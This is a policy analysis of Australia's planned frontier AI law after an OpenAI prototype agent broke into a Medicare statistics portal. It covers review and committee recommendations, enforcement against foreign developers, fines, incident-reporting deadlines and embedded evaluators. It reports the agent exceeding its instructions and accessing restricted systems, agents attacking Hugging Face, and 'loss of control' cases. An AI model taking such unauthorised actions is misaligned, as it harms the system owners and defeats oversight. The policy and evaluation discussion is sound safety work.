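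Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, pointed to the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, which requires proof of intention or knowledge. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't have either, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company or its staff did. Hattie expected that to be very difficult, and OpenAI says it neither intended nor authorised what the model did.

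Nobody has tested his view. When Kate Chaney asked about the case, the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, Information Age reported in November. It saw "no identified need" for further action. The lack of a prosecution doesn't show that OpenAI's conduct was lawful. When a journalist asked Albanese whether it was, he did not answer directly.

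### The rapid review

Albanese's department led a review of the incident by several agencies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and said that work had begun. It did not publish the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

The main recommendations that bear on AI companies are:

- compulsory reports to the government, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents
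- protections that encourage companies to report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities
- criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the new rules
- a new offence of failure to prevent harm by an AI model

Accepting the review's recommendations commits the government to less than it sounds, because the review mostly asked it to "consider" or "explore" changes. The government could consider a new offence, decide against it, and still have done what it agreed to do.

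The proposed offence would avoid Hattie's problem because it would not depend on what the company intended. It would apply when a model does something harmful and the company responsible for developing it did not take reasonable steps to prevent this. Australia already has a law of this type on foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been liable when an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery.

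In the Medicare case, the prosecution would have had a fair argument that OpenAI had not taken reasonable steps. OpenAI cut its research environments off from the live internet soon afterwards, so the precaution was available, and Walsh had called it elementary. Harm would have been harder to prove, since the model took aggregate statistics and technical files that hurt nobody in particular. Parliament would have to decide whether a break-in is enough to count as harm. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, seemed to think so when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

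The review also led the government to check its own systems. iTnews, which describes the portal as an older one, reports that the home affairs department has ordered a stocktake of systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that an AI agent could exploit. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, nevertheless said the review showed that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Nobody outside government can check this without the review's full text. The stocktake suggests some doubt, and in October agencies had to take several websites down for urgent repairs after researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language.

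### The parliamentary committee and its witnesses

Parliament had appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach. The committee had 14 terms of reference and closed submissions on 14 September, 25 days later. The 2023 consultation had stayed open for two months. A petitioner on the campaign site GetUp complained to Chaney, the only independent member, about the timetable and the dominance of the two major parties, and concluded that those parties had very likely settled the findings already. The complaint about the timetable is fair, but it is doubtful that the parties had settled the findings on frontier AI, because the petitioner wrote two days before OpenAI sent its email, and the breach then dominated the committee's early work.

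Australia called for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to appear, but the company offered Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, and the committee heard him on 6 October. An Australian committee can summon people within the country but cannot in practice enforce a summons in San Francisco, so in effect the company chose its own witness. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Kwon apologised to the members and described the new safeguards. Anthropic appeared at the same hearing.

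It is hard to say whether Altman would have told the committee more. A strategy officer can probably answer most questions about notification, though he can't be held to account in the same way as the person who runs the company. A lack of documents hampered the committee more. The government tabled its correspondence with OpenAI on 23 November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, seven weeks after Kwon gave evidence. If members had had those papers on 6 October, they could have asked him about the 29 days and the credentials in much more detail.

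Six days after the hearing, the committee sent Albanese early advice in a letter signed by its Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, the committee recommended that independent experts have access to the companies' systems and report risks to the government. It said companies that deploy frontier models or agents in Australia should track incidents and report them by clear deadlines. It also said the government should watch for the use of AI in developing biological weapons and immediately review the protection of its own data.

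The committee also wanted to require any company that trains frontier models in Australia to give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new models. Australia lacked that kind of access to Anthropic's Mythos in April. The requirement would only help if a company chose to train there.

### The six duties announced on 10 November

Piper Alderman points out that each duty ministers announced on 10 November matches something in the committee's letter. The signatures of both major parties should make the law easier to pass and harder for a later government to abandon the way Labor abandoned the guardrails. The table compares the duties with the June incident.

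| Duty on frontier developers | What it might have changed in June |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Would cover a prototype in training, and so the lack of restrictions on its internet access |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Depends on whether a model that exceeds its instructions counts as a serious risk |
| Allow independent evaluation | Little, unless evaluators can see models before release |
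| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | Would have removed most of the 29-day delay |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Little, since OpenAI already published one |
| Respond to updated standards as the technology changes | Nothing at the time, but it allows rules to follow from such incidents |

The first and fourth duties are therefore the most useful in this kind of case. The third might be more useful against dangers that have not yet occurred, such as a model that can help build a weapon.

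A new regulator would enforce the duties and impose "significant penalties". The AI Safety Institute would supply the technical knowledge and, according to Information Age, carry out the independent assessments. Separating the two jobs makes sense because a developer will show more to a tester who can't fine it, and Britain's institute has obtained its access on those terms. But the regulator will depend on what the Institute finds and passes on. If the Institute has to hand over everything, developers will treat its staff as inspectors, and if it can withhold findings, the regulator may not learn of a breach.

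Staffing is a more immediate problem, because the Institute's present budget would pay for few testers. The Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralston's organisation and the publisher of Information Age, asked about the testers and investigators, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society represents technology workers and so has an interest in jobs for them, but nobody in government seems to have answered its question.

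### What is still undecided

Ministers have promised consultation and further details. Piper Alderman's list of open questions is long, and most of them determine whether the duties will mean anything:

- **Who is covered.** The test could use compute, capability, revenue or something else. A test based on released models might miss a prototype like the one in June.
- **What counts as an incident, and how fast is "rapidly".** Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* says the duty would extend to "misaligned behavior". Developers see a great deal of this in training. If one run in a million went wrong in some way, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports, and a small regulator would struggle to find the important ones.
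- **How deep an independent evaluation goes.** Developers will want to protect trade secrets, and evaluators will want to see unreleased models.
- **The size of the penalties, and whether directors can be liable.** The Digital Duty of Care Act and South Korea's AI law offer very different precedents, one a share of global revenue and the other a token sum.
- **Protection for those who report.**
- **The start date.**

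Australia has "limited use" rules, which restrict how authorities can use what a company volunteers about a cyber incident in later action against it. The committee wants to extend them to information that frontier developers are compelled to provide. One objection is that a company should not get protection just for obeying the law. The argument for the extension is that the developer usually decides whether something in its own records is an incident, and will be more willing to call it one if the report can't be used as evidence for a fine. The committee's version seems a reasonable compromise, since regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. In the June case, that might have meant using Services Australia's own records of the intrusion instead of OpenAI's email.

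These rules would protect companies. Employees who report a danger their company wants to keep quiet need protection from dismissal and lawsuits, which the announcement did not address.

### Forty-six recommendations and a dissent

The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, appeared around the start of December with 46 recommendations. It is more specific about frontier AI than the government is. It envisages evaluators who work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities, which would give them much more access than testing a finished model over the internet. It also proposes a standing parliamentary committee on AI that would be able to question the regulator and the companies.

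Most of the report is about other things. One recommendation would require a licence for large data centres, to enforce standards on power, water and location, but leaves open who would issue it and how it would fit with state planning approvals. Others deal with labelling AI-generated content, monitoring of workers, and chatbots that give legal or financial advice or mental health support, which people need a qualification to provide. The committee also wants more support for Australians who adapt open-weight models. The Australian Academy of Science liked the attention to public computing but not the lack of a funding plan. "Recognising a need isn't the same as meeting it", said Margaret Sheil, its secretary for policy.

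The sharpest disagreement was over copyright. The committee wants developers who train models in Australia to negotiate commercial deals with rights holders they can identify, and wants a payment scheme that also works for individual writers and artists. Developers would have to disclose or summarise their training data, or keep records that an auditor could check. In a dissenting report, Senator Pocock argued that companies should have to ask permission first and opposed any "opt-out" model, under which a company may use a work unless its owner objects. Pocock recommended leaving copyright law unchanged for three years and enforcing it.

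Copyright affects safety here because the government hopes companies will train models in Australia, which it believes would give it more "access and influence". The proposed early access for the Signals Directorate also depends on companies training there. Frontier developers told the committee that current copyright arrangements are a barrier to training in the country. They have an interest in saying so, since they would like cheaper data, but if this is even partly true, the strictest copyright position makes the access condition less likely to apply to anyone. Pocock's position is still defensible, because the law announced in November would cover companies that operate in Australia wherever they train.

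### The "first mover" claim

No bill had reached Parliament by early December 2026, and the recommendations of the committee and the review don't change the law. The timetable has slipped a little. Ministers had aimed to introduce legislation on data centres and frontier models by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, but by November the plan was to publish details by the end of the year and introduce the bill in 2027. Even if the bill passed in March 2027, it would come 38 months after the government conceded that existing law did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, and companies might get more time to comply.

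For now, Albanese's claim that Australia is a "first mover" describes what the government intends to do, and he has made it about two different things. In July the media release promised that the framework for large data centres and AI training would be "the first to be legislated by a government worldwide". That may prove true of the combination of energy, water and training rules if Parliament acts soon. In November he made the claim about a law on frontier safety, where the EU and South Korea already have binding duties in force.

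The earlier critics had a stronger case about which measures were in force. When the government dropped the guardrails, digital risk specialist Malcolm Thatcher wrote that it had "dropped the ball", and Sophia Duan of La Trobe University said that trustworthy AI needed more than voluntary guidance (IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*). The following August, a month after the speech, Mondaq's article still described the instruments in operation as a voluntary safety standard and some official guidance. Since then Parliament has passed the duty of care for online services, and from 10 December 2026 organisations will have to be open about certain automated decisions. Both are binding, but neither governs how a developer trains or tests a frontier model.

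The breach does not fully explain the change, since Albanese had promised legislation two months before he heard about it. But the July release did not include a reporting duty, independent evaluation or a safety regulator, and all three appeared within seven weeks of the breach's public announcement. The breach seems to have influenced the law's content more than the decision to legislate.

Albanese's claim is strongest in online safety. Australia appointed its eSafety Commissioner in 2015, an office that describes itself as the first government agency of its kind, and its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 was the first in the world. Both apply mostly to American companies, and the government kept the ban despite Washington's anger. Henry Fraser, who studies technology law at Queensland University of Technology, thought ministers had either discounted an American backlash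 over AI or decided that domestic opinion mattered more. Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator at the UN who now runs the Tech Policy Design Institute, told TimesLIVE that this record puts Australia in a position to lead other countries towards better AI rules. She left open whether the government would choose to, and how the United States would respond.

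## Which rules a country can enforce on developers abroad

Australia's planned regulator would supervise companies whose staff, computers and records are mostly in California. It could fine them but might struggle to collect. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which their courts enforce foreign judgments for money, except fines and taxes. An Australian fine therefore has force only if the developer keeps money in Australia or wants to go on doing business there.

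Most of the other legal tools have the same limit, but they differ considerably in cost and in how soon anyone would notice a failure.

| Tool | What gives the state a hold | Cost to run | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on selling | The developer wants Australian customers | Moderate | Companies leave, delay releases, or file papers that change nothing |
| Incident reporting | As above, plus fines | Low | Someone else finds the incident first |
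| Independent evaluation | As above, plus promises companies have already made | High | Evaluators complain about access, or miss a fault that later does harm |
| Published safety frameworks | Publicity, and consumer law on false claims | Very low | The company departs from its own framework |
| Government procurement | Contracts | Low | Agencies ask for exemptions |
| Civil liability and the digital duty of care | Australian courts | High for people who sue, moderate for a regulator | Few cases, or very slow ones |
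| Criminal offences | Staff and property in Australia | High | No prosecutions |
| Duties on cloud companies | Data centres in Australia | Moderate | Customers move to servers overseas |
| Duties on deployers (organisations that use AI) | Existing regulators' powers | Low | Deployers can't get answers from the developer |

### How foreign platforms responded to Australian law

Australia has regulated search engines and social media for years, with mixed results, even though it imports both. Jonathan Reynolds's view that a country without developers has no one to regulate would apply equally to these services.

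Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 lets the government force large platforms into arbitration with publishers over payment for news. In January 2021 Google told a Senate committee that it would withdraw its search engine from Australia if the bill passed, and the US Trade Representative's office asked Australia to suspend the plan. In February Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week, and also took down the pages of some health departments and emergency services. Parliament passed the code after amending it to give the platforms more time to reach deals privately. Google stayed, and the two companies signed deals worth more than A$200 million a year, according to the head of the competition regulator.

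The government never formally applied the code to any platform, and in March 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its deals. Meta had also blocked news in Canada in August 2023 over a similar law, and had not restored it two years later. News earned Meta little, so it lost little by giving it up. Google had more to lose by withdrawing search, because search was its main business and Microsoft had publicly offered its own search engine as a replacement.

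An AI developer that left Australia would lose its Australian customers to rivals, so one company's threat to leave is not very credible. A US government order for several developers to withdraw at once would be much more serious.

Australia's ban on social media for children under 16 took effect in December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The companies objected, and Reddit went to the High Court, but they complied at least in part. They had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026, according to the eSafety Commissioner. The Hindustan Times' *Australia to create AI safety regulator, mandatory safety rules* carries a November 2026 headline that Australia will sue Facebook and TikTok over violations, so compliance seems to have slipped since then.

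eSafety's cases against X, formerly Twitter, are the most useful for AI. In 2023 the commissioner fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions about child abuse material. X argued that the notice had lapsed when Twitter merged into a new company, and it lost in the Federal Court in October 2024 and on appeal in July 2025. In April 2024 eSafety also ordered X to remove video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid the posts from users in Australia but refused to hide them elsewhere. A judge declined to extend a temporary order for worldwide removal, partly because other countries would probably ignore it, and eSafety dropped the case.

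Australian courts backed the regulator when it wanted information, but not when it wanted to control what people saw in other countries. Incident reports and safety documents are information. An order to retrain a model would be much closer to the stabbing video case, because most developers sell one model everywhere, so the order would also change what people in other countries use. Rob Sherman of Meta told British parliamentarians that the company does not build separate models for different countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

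A few precedents also involve AI companies. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. In November 2025 a British company that ran popular "nudify" services, which make fake nude images from ordinary photographs, blocked Australian users after a formal warning from eSafety. Australians lost easy access to the services, but the company kept trading elsewhere.

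American threats have grown since 2021. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. That November the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee asked the eSafety commissioner to testify about what he saw as censorship of Americans. Yet in 2025 Trump gave Australia a general tariff of 10%, his lowest rate for any country, when the news code was in force and the under-16 law had passed. He may not treat a law for frontier developers as mildly, because he cares more about AI than about who can use social media in Australia.

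### How large a fine would have to be

The law firm Clayton Utz, in *From Principles to Power Points* (2026), interprets the prime minister's July speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions. The force of those conditions depends on what a developer would lose by breaking them.

OpenAI took in about US$13 billion in 2025, according to press reports, and has grown since. It does not publish a figure for Australia. The table assumes Australians supply 2%, slightly more than their share of the world economy. At the October 2026 exchange rate (US$1 to A$1.43), that makes A$18.6 billion worldwide and A$373 million in Australia. The table applies the maximum penalties in several laws to those figures.

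| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of Australian revenue | Share of worldwide revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Duty of Care Act: 5% of global revenue | A$932m | 250% | 5% |
| EU AI Act: 3% of global revenue | A$559m | 150% | 3% |
| Australian consumer law: 30% of Australian turnover in most large cases | A$112m | 30% | 0.6% |
| Under-16 social media law | A$49.5m | 13% | 0.3% |
| California's frontier law: US$1m per violation | A$1.4m | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
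| South Korea's AI law: 30m won | About A$29,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.001% |

If a country supplies s% of a company's annual revenue, a fine of p% of annual worldwide revenue equals p/s years of local revenue. If Australia supplies 2%, its maximum fine equals two and a half years of Australian revenue. If the true share is 1%, the fine equals five years. At the 2% share, OpenAI would need five years to earn back A$932 million if it kept half its Australian revenue after the cost of running the models. The smaller the market, the more a percentage fine may encourage a company to leave it.

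The maximum fine is therefore partly symbolic, though a company might pay more than its local profits to avoid a precedent that larger countries could copy. A fixed fine is easier to collect, but companies can ignore it much more easily. OpenAI has said that it spends more than US$500,000 a day searching its old records for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, 69 days of searching would cost as much as the largest fine under the social media law, and two days would cost as much as California's.

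A power to suspend a service would probably worry a foreign developer more than a fine, because the state can use it without collecting money from abroad. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that British MPs want a regulator that can pause training as well as suspend services. An Australian power to pause training would not reach developers who train overseas. Australia could enforce a suspension, but this would also cut off Australian hospitals and businesses, so ministers would hesitate to do it. A narrower power, such as a ban on new government contracts or on the sale of the next model, would be easier to use.

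### A deadline applied to the June breach

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in at the Medicare statistics portal by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learnt to give notice "even with partial information".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with this problem by having signatories report in stages, with a short first report, then updates, then a final account. The first report is due within two days of the company learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's Senate Bill 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's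 RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

| Rule | Report due, counting from 12 August | Days sooner than OpenAI's email | Would the breach have counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | Doubtful |
| EU code, five days | 17 August | 24 | Probably, if it was "serious" |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | Probably not |

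The last column matters more than the deadlines. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A model that copies aggregate statistics from a portal does not meet that definition, and New York modelled the final version of its law on California's. Under the EU code, any report would have gone to Brussels, and OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, though the code's five-day category explicitly covers cyberattacks.

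The first of Australia's six planned duties covers security controls and could require monitoring, which might have shortened the 54 days OpenAI apparently took to notice the breach.

White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* quotes Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, as wanting reports "immediately". That is a poor standard because it sets no clear deadline. A first report due within 72 hours, which could be incomplete, would suit the government better. There is little reason to expect opposition to this duty. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome compulsory reporting, and Dave Orr of Anthropic said his company would already notify Australia within days.

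A developer's failure to report an incident would be difficult to detect. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A regulator can't search a developer's logs, since OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data and the Australian institute's whole annual budget would pay for around ten days of it. It could instead check the developer's reports against incidents known to Australian agencies and foreign regulators. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November over what he counted as 80 cases of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Any incident that the developer did not report to Canberra would give the regulator a case.

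### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A law that requires independent evaluation must specify how much an evaluator may see and publish. Until autumn 2026, most outside evaluations were short tests of finished models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers got two days in OpenAI's offices and then four more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

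Two arrangements have since gone further. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with Apollo's at OpenAI.

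| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged papers, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
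| Staff | Not specified | OpenAI approves whom they may speak to |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research treats the right to describe the limits of its own work as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That seems correct, since readers can discount a report if they know what its writers couldn't see.

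OpenAI's other agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

In September, Sam Altman promised assessors employee-like access to OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. It also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The access falls short of Altman's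 promise, but OpenAI had no legal duty to give assessors this access, and an Australian official would currently see much less.

Anthropic offers better terms, but only to some evaluators. It plans three levels of access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio began at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Only METR has the highest. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

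A statute could fix these weaknesses cheaply. It could let the regulator choose evaluators from an approved list, entitle the regulator to the unredacted report, and guarantee evaluators the right to say what they were not shown. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies already pledged to accept independent evaluators, so the US government would find it awkward to call the principle an attack on American business. It might still object to Australia choosing the evaluators.

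Staff are the main expense in reviewing developers from the inside. Keeping six people inside each of three developers, at an assumed A$300,000 a person, would cost A$5.4 million a year, almost three-quarters of the Australian institute's budget. METR raised commitments of about US$71 million (A$102 million) in six months, nearly 14 times that annual budget. The institute already works with frontier developers under non-binding memorandums of understanding and joins other countries in testing models, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. A country of Australia's size would probably use its scarce staff better by reading METR's unredacted reports than by writing its own.

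### Promises, contracts, lawsuits and prosecutions

A duty to publish a safety framework is useful even though it costs a large developer almost nothing and the company writes its own promises, because Australian consumer law penalises false claims about a service. The consumer regulator has used that law against much larger companies. In October 2025 it sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had hidden a cheaper plan from 2.7 million subscribers when it added its AI assistant and raised prices. Within two weeks Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. A developer that published a promise to tell governments about incidents quickly and then waited 29 days could face a similar claim. The regulator would have to show that Australian customers could have been misled, which is harder than in a case about prices.

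The government can enforce a procurement contract without a new law. Agencies could buy only from developers that report any incident affecting an Australian agency, even one that does not involve the product purchased. That would have covered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had been a supplier on those terms. The parliamentary committee's final report also makes recommendations on procurement, according to Piper Alderman. But Australian government contracts are small for the developers, and even a far bigger customer can fail to change a developer's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand that it drop its limits on military uses of its models, although it had a contract worth up to US$200 million.

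Regulators tend to overlook that an Australian who wins damages in a civil claim can ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment, whereas a regulator generally cannot do the same with a fine. Proving the claim is difficult, however, because the evidence of what a model did is on the developer's servers. The June breach is also a bad case for damages, because it cost Services Australia little beyond staff time.

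The new digital duty of care avoids some of this because the regulator can act without an injured person. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* explains that the older Online Safety Act relies on users' complaints. However, the duty would not cover a prototype in training, and collecting fines would still depend on the company wanting to stay in Australia.

Criminal law is the weakest tool against a company abroad. Even with the proposed "failure to prevent" offence, police would need American help to get documents and witnesses, which can take a year or more. Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and the United States has no such offence. A conviction would probably end in a fine that is hard to collect. The offence might still be worth having for the rare case where executives knowingly ignored a danger, because few would want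 to risk arrest on a visit to Australia. It will have failed if several serious incidents lead to no prosecutions.

### Companies with premises in Australia

Cloud companies are easier to regulate than developers because they own data centres in Australia. Operators of critical infrastructure, including some data storage, already have to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. Parliament could also require cloud companies to offer only models whose developers meet the Australian AI Standards, or to keep records that investigators can use. Either rule would cover Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, whose developer may never sell anything in Australia. A business could still avoid the rule by downloading the weights and running them on its own machines or on a rented server in Singapore. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American, so Washington would probably object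 as strongly as it would to a rule for OpenAI.

Websites that share models offer a similar point of control. After eSafety raised concerns in 2025, Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload models to take steps to prevent their use in making child abuse material. The new terms apply to uploaders everywhere, and eSafety, which has a few hundred staff, apparently secured them without a court case.

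Deployers are the easiest to supervise. In late April 2026 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, warned them about relying too heavily on outside AI suppliers and threatened enforcement, according to Claims Journal (2026). Under a standard in force since July 2025, banks' and insurers' contracts for important services must let APRA see the supplier's documents and visit its premises. A bank that depended on a frontier model for a critical operation would therefore have to get a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic to accept Australian inspectors.

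This is probably the least noticed route into a foreign developer's offices. But a bank can avoid the requirement by deciding that the model is not important. A developer can also refuse the terms, and a single Australian bank has little bargaining power. If the requirement were failing, banks would use AI widely but report no critical dependence on it.

### Accepting compliance with European and American rules

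Under recognition of foreign compliance, a regulator treats a company as meeting a local rule if it meets a similar rule elsewhere. Australia does this with medicines. Its regulator can rely on assessments by trusted overseas regulators, but still makes its own decision and collects reports of side effects. If Australia did the same for AI, a developer that followed the EU code or the laws of California and New York would not have to repeat the work for the Australian regulator.

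The parliamentary committee came close to this when it suggested that developers who train models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of safety institutes. The table compares Australia's six planned duties with the EU code and California's law.

| Australian duty | EU code of practice | California | What Australia would lose by accepting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls at every stage | Yes, including protection of weights | The company must describe how it protects unreleased weights | Little |
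| Identify and manage serious risks | Yes: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Catastrophic risks only: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or US$1bn in damage | Harms that are serious for Australia but not catastrophic |
| Independent evaluation | Yes, with exceptions | No, but the company must disclose how it uses outside evaluators | A say in who evaluates |
| Rapid notification | To the AI Office | To the state's emergency office | The warning itself |
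| Published frameworks | Summaries, where needed | In full, apart from redactions | Nothing |
| Follow updated standards | The Commission can update the code | The legislature must act | Control over timing |

A small regulator would save most on the technical work. It would not have to write requirements for testing a model's skill with pathogens, or read long documents that European officials have already read. If that work took ten people at A$300,000 each, avoiding it would save A$3 million a year, or 40% of the institute's budget. Developers would save too, so they would be less likely to delay releases in Australia.

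The main thing Australia loses by relying on foreign rules is notification of incidents. A developer could comply fully with California's law without telling Australia about another incident like the one involving the Medicare portal. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither the Californian nor the European rules require developers to report near misses, or to count related incidents together when each is too small to report alone. Australia's rapid review sought reports of these kinds of event. A fairly simple remedy is for the developer to keep one set of records and send Canberra a separate report, using an Australian definition of an incident.

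Recognising foreign rules also makes Australia's protection depend on foreign politics. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a judge or Congress could remove the Californian and New York rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so Australia would still need its own rules for Meta. If the EU lacked the staff to enforce the code, Australia might be accepting claims of compliance that nobody had checked.

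California's law allows the state's emergency office to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule must declare this, and if it then breaks that rule, it also breaks California's law. Australia could copy this clause for the EU code. A developer that told the Australian government it was following the code would be bound by it under Australian law, and the Australian regulator could penalise a breach whether or not the EU had acted.

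## What to build at home and what to share with other countries

Most rules for foreign developers work only while the companies and the American government tolerate them. A government can also spend money on things it controls more directly, from a small team of testers to a share in an AI model that several allies build together. Some of this spending makes people safer, some makes the country harder to cut off from AI, and some does both. The table lists the main options for Australia, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

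| Option | Rough cost to Australia | What it does for safety | What it does for access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small safety institute | A$7.45 million a year | Tells the government what models can do | Testers may see new models early, if developers and Washington agree |
| Patching critical systems, and contracts that allow a change of supplier | Perhaps A$65 million for a national centre, plus agencies' staff time | Stops many ordinary attacks | Speeds up recovery when one supplier fails |
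| Shared hardware for open-weight models | A$3–5 million for one set of chips, a few hundred million for a national system | Little | Provides a fallback for ordinary work |
| Data-centre sites in exchange for access | Land, power and water more than money | Something, if the deal lets testers in | Helps until Washington intervenes |
| A share of an allied frontier model | About A$14 billion a year for four years | Depends on how the partners run it | Secures it fully, if the project succeeds |

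### How a small institute could spend A$7.45 million a year

If Australia's AI Safety Institute spent its whole budget on staff, it would have no money left for computing. Fifteen people at A$300,000 each, with money for tests, could probably do more than 25 with none. The budget split below is illustrative because the government has published only the total.

| Item | Cost a year | What it would buy |
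|---|---|---|
| Staff | A$4.5 million | Nine testers, two engineers, two analysts who help regulators with incidents, one person for international work and a director |
| Specialism | A$1.5 million | Contracts with outside research groups in one chosen field |
| Computing | A$1 million | Use of commercial models, and rented chips for open-weight ones |
| Joint tests, travel and security | A$0.45 million | Work with foreign institutes, and a secure room |

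The computing money would buy more testing than it seems. The British estimate is about A$130 for a full run of a simulated attack, so ten attempts at each of 50 tasks on ten models would cost about A$650,000. Staff time is scarcer, because people have to design the tasks and interpret the results.

Nine testers can't check every new model for help with weapons, hacking, deception and manipulation. They could cover one subject well, and the best choice is probably AI agents inside government and health systems. The Medicare portal breach gave Australia first-hand evidence of how such agents behave, the institute already studies how agents interact, and foreign testers have little reason to examine Australian systems. Biological weapons would be a poor choice because the tests need specialist laboratories and secret data that Britain and the United States already have.

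The institute can borrow many of its methods from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing bodies. Australia was a founding member of the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members develop tests together and compare their results, but the network has no authority over developers.

The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint test from February 2025, in which members checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a second joint test, from July 2025, which tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore, Japan and Britain led both tests. Singapore has about six million people, so a small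 country can lead this work if it has permanent staff. Australia had no institute yet and relied on CSIRO, the Gradient Institute and companies such as Harmony Intelligence.

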